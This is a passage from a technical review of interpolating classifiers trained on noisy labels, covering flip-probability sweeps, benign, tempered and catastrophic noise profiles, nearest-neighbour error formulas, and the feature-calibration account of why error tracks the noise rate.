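| Mallinar and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 60 epochs | 30 |
| Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026 | Fully connected, MNIST | 0 to 1 | 200 epochs | 10 |

The ResNet-18 sweep has the most runs per point but starts at p = 0.1. It shows how error changes between noise levels, but without a point at p = 0, it can't show how much error the label flips at p = 0.1 added.

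### How precise each point is

Suppose a classifier has a true error of 0.2 and the test set has 10,000 examples. The number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of the measured error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.004.

About 95% of such test sets would give a measured error between 0.192 and 0.208. This range describes the uncertainty for one trained classifier. Training with another seed changes the initial weights and the order of the examples, which produces a different classifier. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of variation between classifiers, but it doesn't correct for a test set that happens to be unusually easy or hard.

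In the 500 CIFAR-10 runs reported in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), accuracies near 90.5% were about as common as accuracies near 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that seeds that do well on one test set do no better than average on another. Much of the variation in accuracy between seeds in ordinary training is therefore luck on a particular test set.

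Comparing the standard deviation between seeds with the binomial standard error helps to show whether the variation comes from more than the finite test set. If networks from different seeds had the same true error and made their mistakes independently, their measured errors would have a standard deviation no larger than the binomial figure. Baygorrea and Gomes' networks fit this description at p = 0, where both numbers are about 0.1 percentage points on MNIST's 10,000 test images. At p = 0.4, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 points and the binomial figure is under 0.5, so some networks were probably better than others, or their mistakes on different images were correlated. Each seed in the main experiment set both the initial weights and the flips, so the ten runs cannot show which of the two caused the extra variation. In the MNIST sweep in *Planning to Learn*, by contrast,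 all 30 seeds used the same corrupted labels, so the error bars leave out any variation due to which labels were wrong.

### How many runs a slope needs

An important use of a sweep is to tell whether error rises one-for-one with p or more slowly. Suppose an experimenter measures the error at two values of p that are a distance d apart, with R independent runs at each, and the standard deviation between runs is σ. The slope between the two points then has a standard error of

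(σ / d) · √(2 / R).

A sweep has an 80% chance of telling a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.8 at the usual 5% significance level when the difference of 0.2 is about 2.8 standard errors. This gives R ≈ 392 · σ²/d², rounded up in the table.

| Distance between the two values of p | Runs at each, σ = 0.01 | Runs at each, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

Doubling the distance between the two values of p improves the precision of the slope estimate as much as quadrupling the number of runs, provided that the curve is straight between them. Even where the formula allows a single run, the experimenter needs several to estimate σ. Three to five runs per point are usually enough to measure the slope across a wide range of p. Measuring it near p = 0 takes many more runs and a larger test set.

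Khan and Misri trained only one model at each noise level. At p = 0.1, accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower than with clean labels, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher. They computed this interval by comparing the two models on the same 1,065 test items and counting only the items that exactly one model got right. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have made the interval nearly twice as wide. However, the interval does not account for variation between seeds. The model trained at p = 0.1 disagreed with a clean one on 8.1% of the items, less than the 9.5% average disagreement between two models trained on clean labels with different seeds.

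### Reading curves at several training set sizes

Benign, tempered and catastrophic describe how the error behaves as n grows without limit, so a sweep at one n cannot show which applies. The table gives invented clean errors at p = 0.2 for three methods that look identical at n = 4,000.

| n | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
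| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.30 |
| 64,000 | 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.40 |

If the Bayes error is zero, overfitting appears to be benign for A, tempered for B and becoming catastrophic for C. More data usually lowers the error at p = 0 too, so the experimenter should also plot the increase e(p) − e(0) against n. Otherwise, a method that is only learning the task better could appear to be getting more robust to noise.

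Even a long series of training set sizes can mislead. An error proportional to 1/log n approaches zero as n grows, but if it were 0.200 at n = 25,000, it would still be 0.187 at n = 50,000. With only a few runs per point, that decline could easily be mistaken for a plateau. A method can also look harmless until n is large enough. Mallinar and colleagues found that the error of one kernel method began to grow only beyond a critical n, which was larger for higher-dimensional inputs. They estimated their noise profiles from large but finite training sets. Wen and colleagues considered convergence to zero error too hard to verify on a dataset of limited size, so they tested whether accuracy drops as a network fits more of its training data. Their test needs only one n, but it compares stages of training and does not measure the error's limit as n grows.

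With a fixed number of epochs, reducing the training set size n also reduces the number of weight updates. Khan and Misri's model received 12 updates on their smallest training set, which had 143 examples, and 160 on the full set. When they trained on the small set for about 160 updates, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a single run. For an interpolating classifier, training to the same loss at every n largely avoids this problem. The experimenter also has to decide whether the network stays the same size or grows with n, because these are two different learning methods and may have different limits.

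Extrapolating from a fitted formula cannot replace testing larger training sets. Khan and Misri fitted a formula to their clean-label results at seven training set sizes, and it predicted that accuracy would level off at 99.9%. A second language model labeled 3.5% of the test examples differently, so a realistic ceiling is probably closer to 97%.

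## Benign, tempered and catastrophic curves

Mallinar and colleagues sort methods into benign, tempered and catastrophic by the error they approach as the training set grows.

### Definitions for K classes

The terms benign, tempered and catastrophic describe learning procedures. A learning procedure specifies, for every n, how to turn a training set of n examples into a classifier. Examples include one-nearest-neighbour and training a given network until it fits every label. The steps may vary with n; for example, a procedure may use a larger network for a larger training set. The expected error at a given n is the average over all training sets of that size and over any randomness in training, such as a network's initial weights.

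With K equally common classes, a uniformly random guess has an error of 1 − 1/K. The class of a procedure depends on the limit of its expected error as n grows:

| Class | Limit of the expected error |
|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes error |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes error and below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K |

The error might also never settle on a limit, but Mallinar and colleagues know of no reasonable algorithm that behaves this way.

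The noise profile repeats this limit for every flip probability. If S(n, p) is a training set of n examples with flip probability p, A is the learning procedure and e is the clean error of the resulting classifier, the noise profile is

P(p) = lim (n → ∞) E[ e( A(S(n, p)) ) ],

where E averages over training sets and over randomness in training. Only the training labels have flips. Scoring on flipped test labels would change the height of the curve but not the class, as long as the flips are symmetric and p is below the level at which labels carry no information. The conversion formula multiplies the excess error by a positive number, so a zero excess stays zero, and it turns an error at chance level into exactly the same error.

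### The limiting curves for two classes

Suppose again that half of all mangoes are good and that colour and softness determine which ones, so the clean Bayes error is zero. On clean test labels, the three kinds of noise profile look like this:

- A benign profile is zero for every p below 1/2 and jumps to 1/2 at p = 1/2.
- A tempered profile lies between zero and 1/2. It typically starts to rise at small p and reaches 1/2 at p = 1/2.
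- A catastrophic profile is at 1/2 for any p above zero, even if the error at p = 0 is zero.

At finite n, the curves have steep slopes instead of jumps. As n grows, a benign procedure's curve flattens on the left and steepens near p = 1/2, while a catastrophic procedure's curve steepens near p = 0. Two-class plots usually stop at p = 1/2. Above that, the clean error of a procedure that learns well from the labels approaches 1, which is worse than chance, and the three definitions don't cover this case.

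Many tempered curves are nearly linear, but "tempered" describes a curve's limit as n grows, not its shape. The line e = p is a tempered profile if it persists as n grows, but so is a bent curve that stays near zero until p = 0.1, or a horizontal line at 20%. A straight curve at one n also need not belong to a tempered procedure. If a method's error were 100p/√n, its curve would be e = p at n = 10,000 but e = p/10 at n = 1,000,000, and the limit would be zero.

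### Nearest neighbours, worked in full

Nearest-neighbour voting is simple enough to calculate the whole profile by hand. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new mango the majority verdict of the k most similar mangoes in the notebook. Take a new mango far enough from the border between good and bad that all k neighbours share its true verdict. The careless friend miscopied each neighbour's verdict independently with probability p, so the vote is wrong when more than half of the k copied verdicts are wrong. For odd k, this has probability

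e = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbours out of k.

With one neighbour, the formula gives e = p. With three, it gives the familiar error of the three-neighbour vote:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With five, the vote fails if three, four or five copied verdicts are wrong:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵.

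| Neighbours | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.216 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.317 |
| 11 | below 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.078 | 0.247 |

If the nearest neighbour's label breaks ties, an even number of neighbours gives the same error as one fewer, so two neighbours have the same error as one, and four the same as three.

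These formulas ignore mangoes near the border, whose neighbours may include both kinds. As n grows, each mango's neighbours get closer to it, and the strip of mangoes with mixed neighbours shrinks to nothing. The formulas therefore give the noise profile for the whole test set, and every rule in the table is tempered. The one-neighbour profile is a straight line, while the others start flat and bend upwards. In a sweep that stopped at p = 0.05, the three-neighbour rule would have an error of only 0.7% and could easily look benign.

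No fixed number of neighbours reaches zero error, but a growing number does. It is common to let k grow with n, as Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, note. A standard bound, which Nikolaou uses for this rule, states that for p below 1/2 the vote fails with probability at most

exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).

If k is about log n, the bound becomes n raised to the power −2(1/2 − p)², which goes to zero as n grows. The neighbours still get closer to the new mango, because log n becomes a negligible fraction of n. The profile is then zero for every p below 1/2, so the rule is benign.

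The error can approach zero very slowly as n grows. Rounding the natural logarithm of n to the nearest odd number gives 7 neighbours for a notebook of 1,000 mangoes and 13 for a notebook of a million. Between these two sizes, the error away from the border falls from 3.3% to 0.7% at p = 0.2, but only from 29% to 23% at p = 0.4. The error curve for this benign rule would therefore still rise steeply on the right at any realistic n.

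Voting among several neighbours does not interpolate, since the neighbours can outvote a training mango's own label. A small change restores interpolation without affecting the limit. If a mango is already in the notebook, the modified rule returns its recorded verdict, right or wrong. Otherwise, it takes a vote among log n neighbours. New mangoes practically never match an old one exactly, so the lookup almost never matters at test time. As n grows, the map approaches the dotted map, which is correct everywhere except at the miscopied mangoes. Nikolaou's specially constructed learner works the same way, with a majority vote among training examples that share the one informative feature. An interpolating classifier can therefore have a benign profile, even though one-nearest-neighbour does not.

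### The connection to Cover and Hart

Cover and Hart's 1967 result, that the limiting error of one-nearest-neighbour is at most twice the Bayes error, assumes that test labels have the same noise as training labels. If test labels are also flipped with probability p, the rule's error is 2p(1 − p) and the Bayes error is p, so their ratio is 2(1 − p), which is just under two when p is small. In that case, flipped test labels and flipped neighbour labels each contribute about p to the error.

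For K classes and Bayes error b, Cover and Hart's bound is b(2 − bK/(K − 1)). If labels are certain before symmetric flips with probability p, then b = p. Substituting a clean error of e = p into the formula that converts clean error to noisy-label error gives p(2 − pK/(K − 1)), which equals the bound. Evenly spread label noise is therefore the worst case for one-nearest-neighbour at a given Bayes error.

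The theorem's factor of two does not bound the error on clean test labels, because the theorem assumes that training and test labels come from the same distribution. The clean Bayes error of the mangoes is zero, and so is twice that error, but the rule's clean error is p.

Cover and Hart also assumed that label probabilities vary with some continuity between inputs, an assumption absent from later proofs. In terms of the three classes, they showed that a rule that memorises its data is catastrophic only if the labels carry no information.

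### Sweeps of interpolating networks

There is no such formula for neural networks, so Mallinar and colleagues had to rely on experiments. Their main example was a sweep on animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet 28×10, which has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They left out frogs and horses so that each class had four kinds. As n grew, the curves settled on a limit above zero, whereas those of a benign network would have fallen towards zero for every p below 1/2.

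The same network gave a tempered profile on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with p up to 0.9. VGG-19, an older image network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, also gave one on CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset that adds images from ImageNet. Mallinar and colleagues had the resources for only one run of the VGG-19 experiment, though results for their other networks varied little from run to run.

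On image tasks, a network can make errors because it failed to learn part of the task or because it fitted wrong labels. A synthetic experiment removed the first source of error by giving every input the same correct label. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The experimenters changed a share p of the training labels to the other class and trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units until it fitted them all. Since the correct label doesn't depend on the input, always predicting the more common training label would give zero error for any p below 1/2, once n is large enough for the correct label to be reliably in the majority.

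The correct label in this task is the same for every input, but the interpolating networks did not learn this constant answer, even with slight label noise and as many as 360,000 training examples. Any error comes from the flipped labels, since without them the training set would contain only one label. The experiment therefore rules out the difficulty of image tasks as the only explanation for tempered curves.

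Across these classification tasks, the profiles seemed to approach a line of slope one, the same as for one-nearest-neighbour. Mallinar and colleagues stress that tempered overfitting does not imply this shape, since many others were possible.

### Early-stopped networks

Two of the experiments compared interpolating networks with networks whose training ended before they had fitted the noise. On MNIST, Mallinar and colleagues trained two identical fully connected networks to tell even digits from odd ones, one for a single pass through the data and the other until it interpolated. They also ran one-nearest-neighbour and a vote among about log n nearest neighbours on the same data. As n grew, the errors of the briefly trained network and the log n vote approached zero even with flipped labels, while those of the interpolating network and one-nearest-neighbour stayed above zero.

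The other comparison trained Wide ResNets on photographs of house numbers, using only the digits zero and one. When training stopped early, the error was low at sizeable noise levels and approached zero as n grew, whereas training to interpolation produced curves that quickly settled on a roughly straight line. The same architecture can thus belong to two classes, depending on when training stops.

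Another experiment tracked the change during training. The network had to predict a number rather than a class. The correct value was always 1, and the training targets had added noise with a variance of 1. No predictor can have an expected squared error below 1 on equally noisy test targets. Early in training, training and test error fell together until both were close to 1. The training error then dropped below 1, which is possible only by fitting the noise, and the test error rose for the rest of the run, levelling off above 1. More data did not bring this final error down to 1.

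The large, deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hardly benefited from early stopping, but this need not contradict these results. In further runs, they varied the share of randomly labelled images from zero to 80% and n from 1,536 to 9,216. A residual network fitted every random label in all of these conditions, and its test error always ended close to the lowest value of the run, though that final error differed a lot between conditions. The error was therefore stable within each training run, whereas a benign procedure has to approach the Bayes error as n grows. A network whose error never rises late in training may still be tempered, because even its lowest error may be too high.

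The effect of random labels also depends on which classes have them. Patches of wrong predictions around the randomly labelled automobiles may have affected few of the test images, which showed only cats and dogs. When the cats and dogs had random labels instead, and training used squared error, some of the larger networks finished with test error visibly above its minimum. The advantage of early stopping is therefore well supported on MNIST and house numbers, but its size on other tasks and networks is less certain.

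### Proofs for networks

Later theoretical work supports the idea that interpolating networks can avoid catastrophic overfitting, though for networks that no one trains in practice. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that the error is not much worse than the Bayes error for both the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels and a network drawn at random from those that fit them. It assumes that a smaller "teacher" network produced the correct labels. A larger network can then fit the noisy labels if one part copies the teacher, another detects the mislabelled training examples, and two extra layers flip the teacher's output on those examples.

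The theorem requires n to be large compared with D² log D, but small enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice, because two copies of an input with opposite labels would make interpolation impossible. So if there are only finitely many possible inputs, the theorem does not apply in the limit Mallinar and colleagues use, where n grows indefinitely while D stays fixed.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, also study a randomly drawn interpolating network, with weights that can take any value in a bounded range. For networks that output numbers, they bound the probability of a wrong output on a new input by roughly the share of corrupted training labels times the width of the network, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, but it is weak for wide networks. At a width of 100, a corrupted share of 1% already gives a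 bound of 1, which every probability satisfies. Neither result covers gradient descent, the training method used in every network sweep described here.

### What the classification leaves out

Tempered methods can have very different errors. At p = 0.2, the one-nearest-neighbour and eleven-nearest-neighbour rules are both tempered, but their limiting errors are 20% and 1.2%. The height of the profile at the expected noise level is therefore more informative than the class when one is choosing between two tempered methods.

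A rule's class can also change with p, because the limit is taken separately for each flip probability. Suppose a rule uses the verdicts on about log n neighbours and classifies a mango as bad only if more than 80% of them are "bad". For p below 0.2, its error goes to zero, so it is benign. For p between 0.2 and 0.5, fewer than 80% of the verdicts around even a bad mango tend to be "bad", so the rule classifies every mango as good and is wrong half of the time, which makes it catastrophic.

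The terms benign, tempered and catastrophic apply to a recipe that produces a network at every n, so "this network is tempered" is shorthand for a claim about the recipe, not about a single trained model. A recipe for interpolating networks must eventually increase the network's size as n grows, because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot fit an unlimited number of noisy labels. Mallinar and colleagues kept each network's size fixed and used only values of n at which it could still interpolate.

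The class also does not identify the cause of the error. A non-interpolating procedure may be tempered because it underfits. If the true border between good and bad mangoes is curved, a procedure that can draw only straight borders will keep making mistakes near the curve, however many correctly labelled mangoes it is trained on. Its error therefore stays above zero even at p = 0, where there is no label noise. A procedure that classifies every mango as good has an error of 1/2 and counts as catastrophic, although it has not fitted anything. Attributing a high profile to fitting wrong labels requires both the value at p = 0 and a check that the procedure interpolates.

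Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for networks comes from datasets of at most moderate size, and they leave open whether interpolating networks are benign or catastrophic on other tasks. The kernel method whose error grows only beyond a critical n is catastrophic under their theory, but it still looked tempered on MNIST.

Nikolaou's synthetic task gives another ambiguous case. On noisy labels, an interpolating network with 512 hidden units had an excess error of 0.051 at n = 256 and 0.075 at n = 4,096. Nikolaou describes the network as tempered, but the measurements cover only three training set sizes and do not show whether the excess will stop rising before it reaches 0.35, the value for random guessing on this task.

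Nikolaou also defines "catastrophic" differently, calling an interpolating procedure catastrophic if its most frequent answer over many fresh training sets remains wrong on a non-negligible share of inputs. A procedure that is consistently wrong on 5% of inputs and right on the rest would be catastrophic under this definition but tempered under the original one.

In adversarial training, which prepares a network for inputs that an attacker has modified, "catastrophic overfitting" has an unrelated meaning. It means that a network trained on fast, single-step attacks suddenly loses almost all resistance to stronger, multi-step attacks, while still resisting the single-step ones. This can happen even when every training label is correct.

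## Why many interpolating networks trace a line of slope one

Mallinar and colleagues found that their interpolating networks had noise profiles close to the line e = p. They called this "not at all trivial" and noted that theory had yet to explain it. In their theory of kernel regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes, the added error is also proportional to the noise, but the constant is usually below one.

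### Predictions that look like samples

Nakkiran and Bansal had described the pattern in a more general form two years earlier. They labeled 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as either "animal" or "object", then changed the label of each cat to "object" with probability 0.3, which made about 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a Wide ResNet on these labels until it had no training errors. The network classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects, and the other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels had no separate category for cats.

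The best classifier would label every cat an animal, because 70% of cats have that label. The network behaved more like a sampler, which picks a label at random from those of similar training inputs. A trained network always gives the same photograph the same label, so the randomness appears only across different cats or across networks trained on different data.

In another experiment, they numbered the ten classes from 0 to 9 and labelled each image of class k as 1 with probability k/10 and as 0 otherwise. In each class, the share of test images that the network labelled 1 was again close to the share in the training data.

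Ordinary generalization means that a classifier's error rate is similar on training and test inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal's distributional generalization extends this to many other statistics, such as the share of cats classified as objects. Formally, the average of T(x, f(x)) must be similar on training and test inputs for every function T in some large family, where f(x) is the prediction for input x. Because an interpolating classifier reproduces the wrong training labels, its predictions on new inputs should contain the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates.

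### Feature calibration

This match can't hold for arbitrarily small groups of inputs, so Nakkiran and Bansal limit it to groups that the model is able to learn. Let L be a way of dividing inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. L is distinguishable if the same kind of model, trained on n examples labelled with their groups, puts a new input in the correct group with probability at least 1 − ε. Feature calibration is the conjecture that, for every distinguishable L, the pairs

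(L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y)

have nearly the same distribution. Here f is an interpolating classifier trained on the actual, noisy labels, and y is a noisy label for x. "Nearly" means that the probability of any event defined by the group and the label differs by at most ε.

The Wide ResNet can distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes, misclassifying about 4% of test images. A fully connected network with 37% error cannot distinguish them, and it reproduced the noise pattern less well. It often confuses cats with dogs, so it cannot treat cats differently from dogs.

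The test of the conjecture most like a flip probability sweep relabelled training images of one CIFAR-10 class as another with probability p, for values of p between 0 and 1. The share of the first class's test images that the classifier labelled as the second stayed close to p throughout. For the best possible classifier, this share would jump from zero to one at p = 0.5. In a harder test, training images in each class kept their label with probability 0.5 or received one of two other labels, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The test predictions had nearly the same proportions. Decision trees also reproduced the noise when trained on DNA sequences with one class partly relabelled.

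The conjecture also covers mistakes that networks make without added label noise. AlexNet, an early image network, classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly but labels 98.4% of dogs as dogs. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and the network labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it often gives that label to the wrong dogs.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy labels. Their accuracy fell as the noise increased, but they still predicted all ten classes about equally often. This is weak evidence for the sampler account, because a classifier that guesses uniformly at random would also predict each class about equally often.

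### From calibration to a straight line

Feature calibration limits how far a sweep can stray from the line e = p. Let L be the correct class. Trained on clean labels, the model has error e(0), so L is distinguishable with ε = e(0). A noisy label differs from the correct class with probability p, and a prediction differs from it with probability e(p). According to the conjecture, these two probabilities differ by at most ε, so

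|e(p) − p| ≤ e(0).

For example, a network with an intercept of 4% should have a clean error between 26% and 34% at p = 0.3. If the intercept goes to zero as n grows, the noise profile approaches the line e = p.

A simple model of a sampler gives the curve's shape when the intercept is above zero. Suppose the classifier copies the recorded label of one training example, and that this example belongs to a different class from the new input with probability e(0). The copied label is correct if the two classes match and the label was not flipped, or if they differ and the flip happened to produce the right class. This gives

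e(p) = p + (1 − pK/(K − 1)) · e(0),

which has the same form as the conversion from clean to noisy-label error. The slope is 1 − e(0) · K/(K − 1), or 0.89 for ten classes and an intercept of 10%. A slope slightly below one is therefore what a sampler should produce on a task that it has not fully learned.

### The proof for nearest neighbours

Nakkiran and Bansal prove feature calibration for one-nearest-neighbour. Let x′ be the training example nearest to a new input x, and let y′ be its recorded label, which is also the prediction for x. The proof replaces the pair (L(x), y′) with an ordinary labelled example in two steps:

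1. If nearest neighbours can distinguish L, then x and x′ are in the same group except with probability ε. Replacing L(x) with L(x′) therefore changes the probability of any event by at most ε.
2. Suppose that x′, averaged over training sets, has nearly the same distribution as a random input, with a difference of at most δ. The pair (L(x′), y′) then has the distribution of an ordinary noisy example, again up to δ.

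The total difference is at most ε + δ. The proof holds for any input dimension and any way of measuring distance, and it does not require label probabilities to vary smoothly between inputs.

The theorem fails for a majority vote among k neighbours, but it holds for a rule that copies the label of one neighbour picked at random from the k. If 70% of a mango's neighbours are labelled "good", the random pick returns "good" 70% of the time, while a vote returns it almost every time when k is large. Ensembles, which combine the votes of many classifiers, make fewer errors than a sampler for the same reason. If each member's answer is like a random draw from the label distribution, the majority answer is usually the most probable label. Random forests and ensembles of interpolating networks came much closer to the best classifier than their individual members did.

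Nakkiran and Bansal also tested whether classifiers behave like samplers on individual inputs. They trained 100 kernel classifiers on random sets of 5,000 MNIST digits in which 40% of the zeros had the label "one". For each test digit, they compared how often the classifiers predicted each label with that label's true probability under the noise. The average difference was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about a tenth of the test digits are zeros, so classifiers that ignored the noise and made no other mistakes would have an average difference of about 0.04.

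### Slope one for the smallest and the typical network

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* derives slope one for the smallest interpolating network and for a randomly drawn one, without using distances between inputs. It assumes two classes, inputs that are binary strings, and networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1.

If the flips are independent of the inputs and p is below 1/2, the expected noisy-label error of both networks is close to 2p(1 − p) when n is large but inputs still rarely repeat. This corresponds to a clean error of p. The result bounds the average error from below as well as above, so the overfitting is not benign. For the random network, the theorem is informative only when the network has few units compared with n, although it can have more weights than examples. If the flips depend on the input, the theorems give only an upper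 bound of 1 − p^p · (1 − p)^(1 − p) on the noisy-label error. At p = 0.1 this bound is 0.28, compared with an error of about 0.18 for independent flips.

A simplified counting argument shows why the error settles at p. Consider a mango map that is wrong on a share e of all mangoes. To fit the miscopied notebook, it has to be wrong on all pn miscopied mangoes and right on all the others. A map chosen without looking at the notebook does this with probability

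e^(pn) · (1 − e)^((1 − p)n),

which is highest when e = p. The less likely a fit is, the more information it takes to specify a map that fits. At p = 0.1, this takes about 0.47 bits per training example if e = 0.1, but 0.68 bits if e = 0.01 and 0.64 bits if e = 0.3. A map with very few errors has to place its wrong patches precisely on the miscopied mangoes, and that precision is expensive. The paper constructs a network that memorises the flips with close to the minimum number of weights. The smallest network can be no larger than this, so it has no weights to spare for greater precision.

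The theorems require at least 16 layers, the construction is wider than n^(3/4) units, and neither theorem covers the gradient descent used in the sweeps. Madhow and Wang's result for random networks is only an upper bound, so a curve far below e = p would also satisfy it.

### Storing noise without expressing it

A rule that looks up training inputs and takes a vote for new ones interpolates but is benign, so interpolation alone does not produce slope one. Nikolaou explains the difference by separating the noise that a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Every interpolating model stores all the label noise, because anyone with the training inputs can recover the labels from its predictions. In Nikolaou's two-class task with 4,096 training examples, the stored noise is about 2,437 bits, or 0.595 per example, for every interpolating learner.

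Retraining a learner many times on fresh training sets and recording its prediction for the same new input x would show how much of this noise reaches new predictions. The expressed information V(x) is the entropy of these predictions. It is zero if the prediction never changes and one bit if the predictions split evenly between two classes. The modal prediction is the most frequent one, and the learner has modal bias at x if it differs from the best classifier's prediction.

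With two classes, let π be the probability that a prediction differs from the modal one. V is a function of π:

V = π · log₂(1/π) + (1 − π) · log₂(1/(1 − π)).

If the correct labels are certain before flipping and there is no modal bias, the clean error is the average of π over inputs. A sampler has π = p, which gives a line of slope one. For a benign learner, π approaches zero as n grows. If π is between zero and p, the learner's curve falls below the line of slope one, even though the learner fits just as much label noise.

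The table shows Nikolaou's five interpolating learners. The excess errors are on noisy labels, for which the Bayes error is 0.15.

| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup with majority vote | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

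Modal bias was negligible for all of them, so nearly all of the excess error comes from expressed noise. A perfect sampler would express 0.595 bits and have an excess error of p(1 − 2p) at each input, which averages 0.10 because p is 0.2 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the rest. One-nearest-neighbour and the decision tree do slightly worse. Sixteen of the input features are irrelevant, so these two learners probably also copy labels from examples with a different correct label.

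Nikolaou's interpolating neural network expressed less noise than a sampler. As n grew from 256 to 4,096, its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits, and its excess error rose to 0.075. If the network approaches a sampler as n grows, its excess error should level off near 0.10. Larger training sets could test this prediction.

### What two trained copies reveal

Nakkiran and Bansal also conjecture that two interpolating classifiers of the same type, trained on separate training sets, agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the test labels. They call this the agreement property. It follows from the sampler account if the second classifier's prediction can stand in for the test label. It held approximately for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods on small pictures of clothing, and for decision trees on 92 tabular datasets.

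When the training labels are noisy, the property holds only if the test labels have the same noise. Suppose two nearest-neighbour maps of the mangoes each err independently with probability p. They agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which is also the accuracy of each map on noisy labels. At p = 0.2 this is 68%, while the accuracy on clean labels is 80%.

The agreement property holds on average but not for individual inputs. In a test with a kernel method and 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the average probability of agreement was within 0.008 of the average probability of a correct answer. On individual images, the two probabilities differed by 0.133 on average, with positive and negative differences cancelling out, so agreement on a particular image is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and Bansal left open why these differences cancel. *Model Agreement via Anchoring*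 (2026) notes that their work and related work do not establish when, or how quickly, independently trained models come to agree.

Nikolaou shows that the property fails for benign learners. With two classes, two copies disagree at a given input with probability 2π(1 − π). For a sampler on labels flipped with probability p, this is 2p(1 − p), the same as its noisy-label error. For a benign learner, disagreement goes to zero while the noisy-label error stays at the Bayes error. Disagreement therefore tracks excess error, not total error. Nikolaou measured it in separate runs with ten copies of each learner:

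| Learner | Noisy-label error | Disagreement, fresh training sets | Disagreement, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup with majority vote | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 0.273 | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.280 | 0.306 | 0.103 |

An experimenter can use disagreement to estimate clean error without test labels. If the correct labels are certain before flipping and there is no modal bias, the average of π lies between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. A disagreement rate of 30% then implies a clean error between 15% and 30%.

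The estimate fails if both copies make the same mistakes. Two classifiers limited to straight borders may agree almost everywhere and still be wrong near a curved one. The copies also need separate training examples with independent flips. One-nearest-neighbour gives identical predictions when trained twice on the same training set, so comparing copies that differ only in random seed detects none of its expressed noise. Cross-validation with more than two folds has a similar problem, because the training sets overlap and share many wrong labels. Nikolaou recommends training the two copies on disjoint halves of the data.

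### Where the account falls short

The MNIST sweep by Baygorrea and Gomes does not fit the conjecture well. Their fully connected networks had an intercept of 1.5%, so feature calibration predicts an error between 18.5% and 21.5% at p = 0.2, but the measured error was 14.5%. The networks failed to memorise 2% to 4% of the wrong labels, but this would lower the error by less than one percentage point. The error was also too low at p = 0.4 (34.1%), but it matched the line at p = 0.8. The slope was about 0.65 between p = 0 and p = 0.2, and about 1.15 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.8. Votes among a few neighbours also produce curves that start below the line and then steepen, so the networks may have averaged over several nearby labels. The curve might also move closer to the line with more data.

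Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that locality causes the sampler behaviour. A trained network may act like a nearest-neighbour rule in a space of learned features, so that a wrong label affects only inputs that the network treats as similar. This would explain why noise in the cat labels affected cats but not dogs, and why randomly labelled automobiles barely harmed predictions for cats and dogs in the large, deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová. The smaller networks may have got worse because they separated automobiles from animals less well.

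Locality explains where the errors occur but not how many there are, since a vote among log n neighbours is also local yet benign. Slope one requires each prediction to follow roughly one noisy label rather than the consensus of many. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a rule that weights every training label by its distance from the new input. In the tempered case, the rule's clean error is at most about p, ignoring logarithmic factors, and at least some polynomial in p. These bounds allow the error curve to fall well below the slope-one line at small p.

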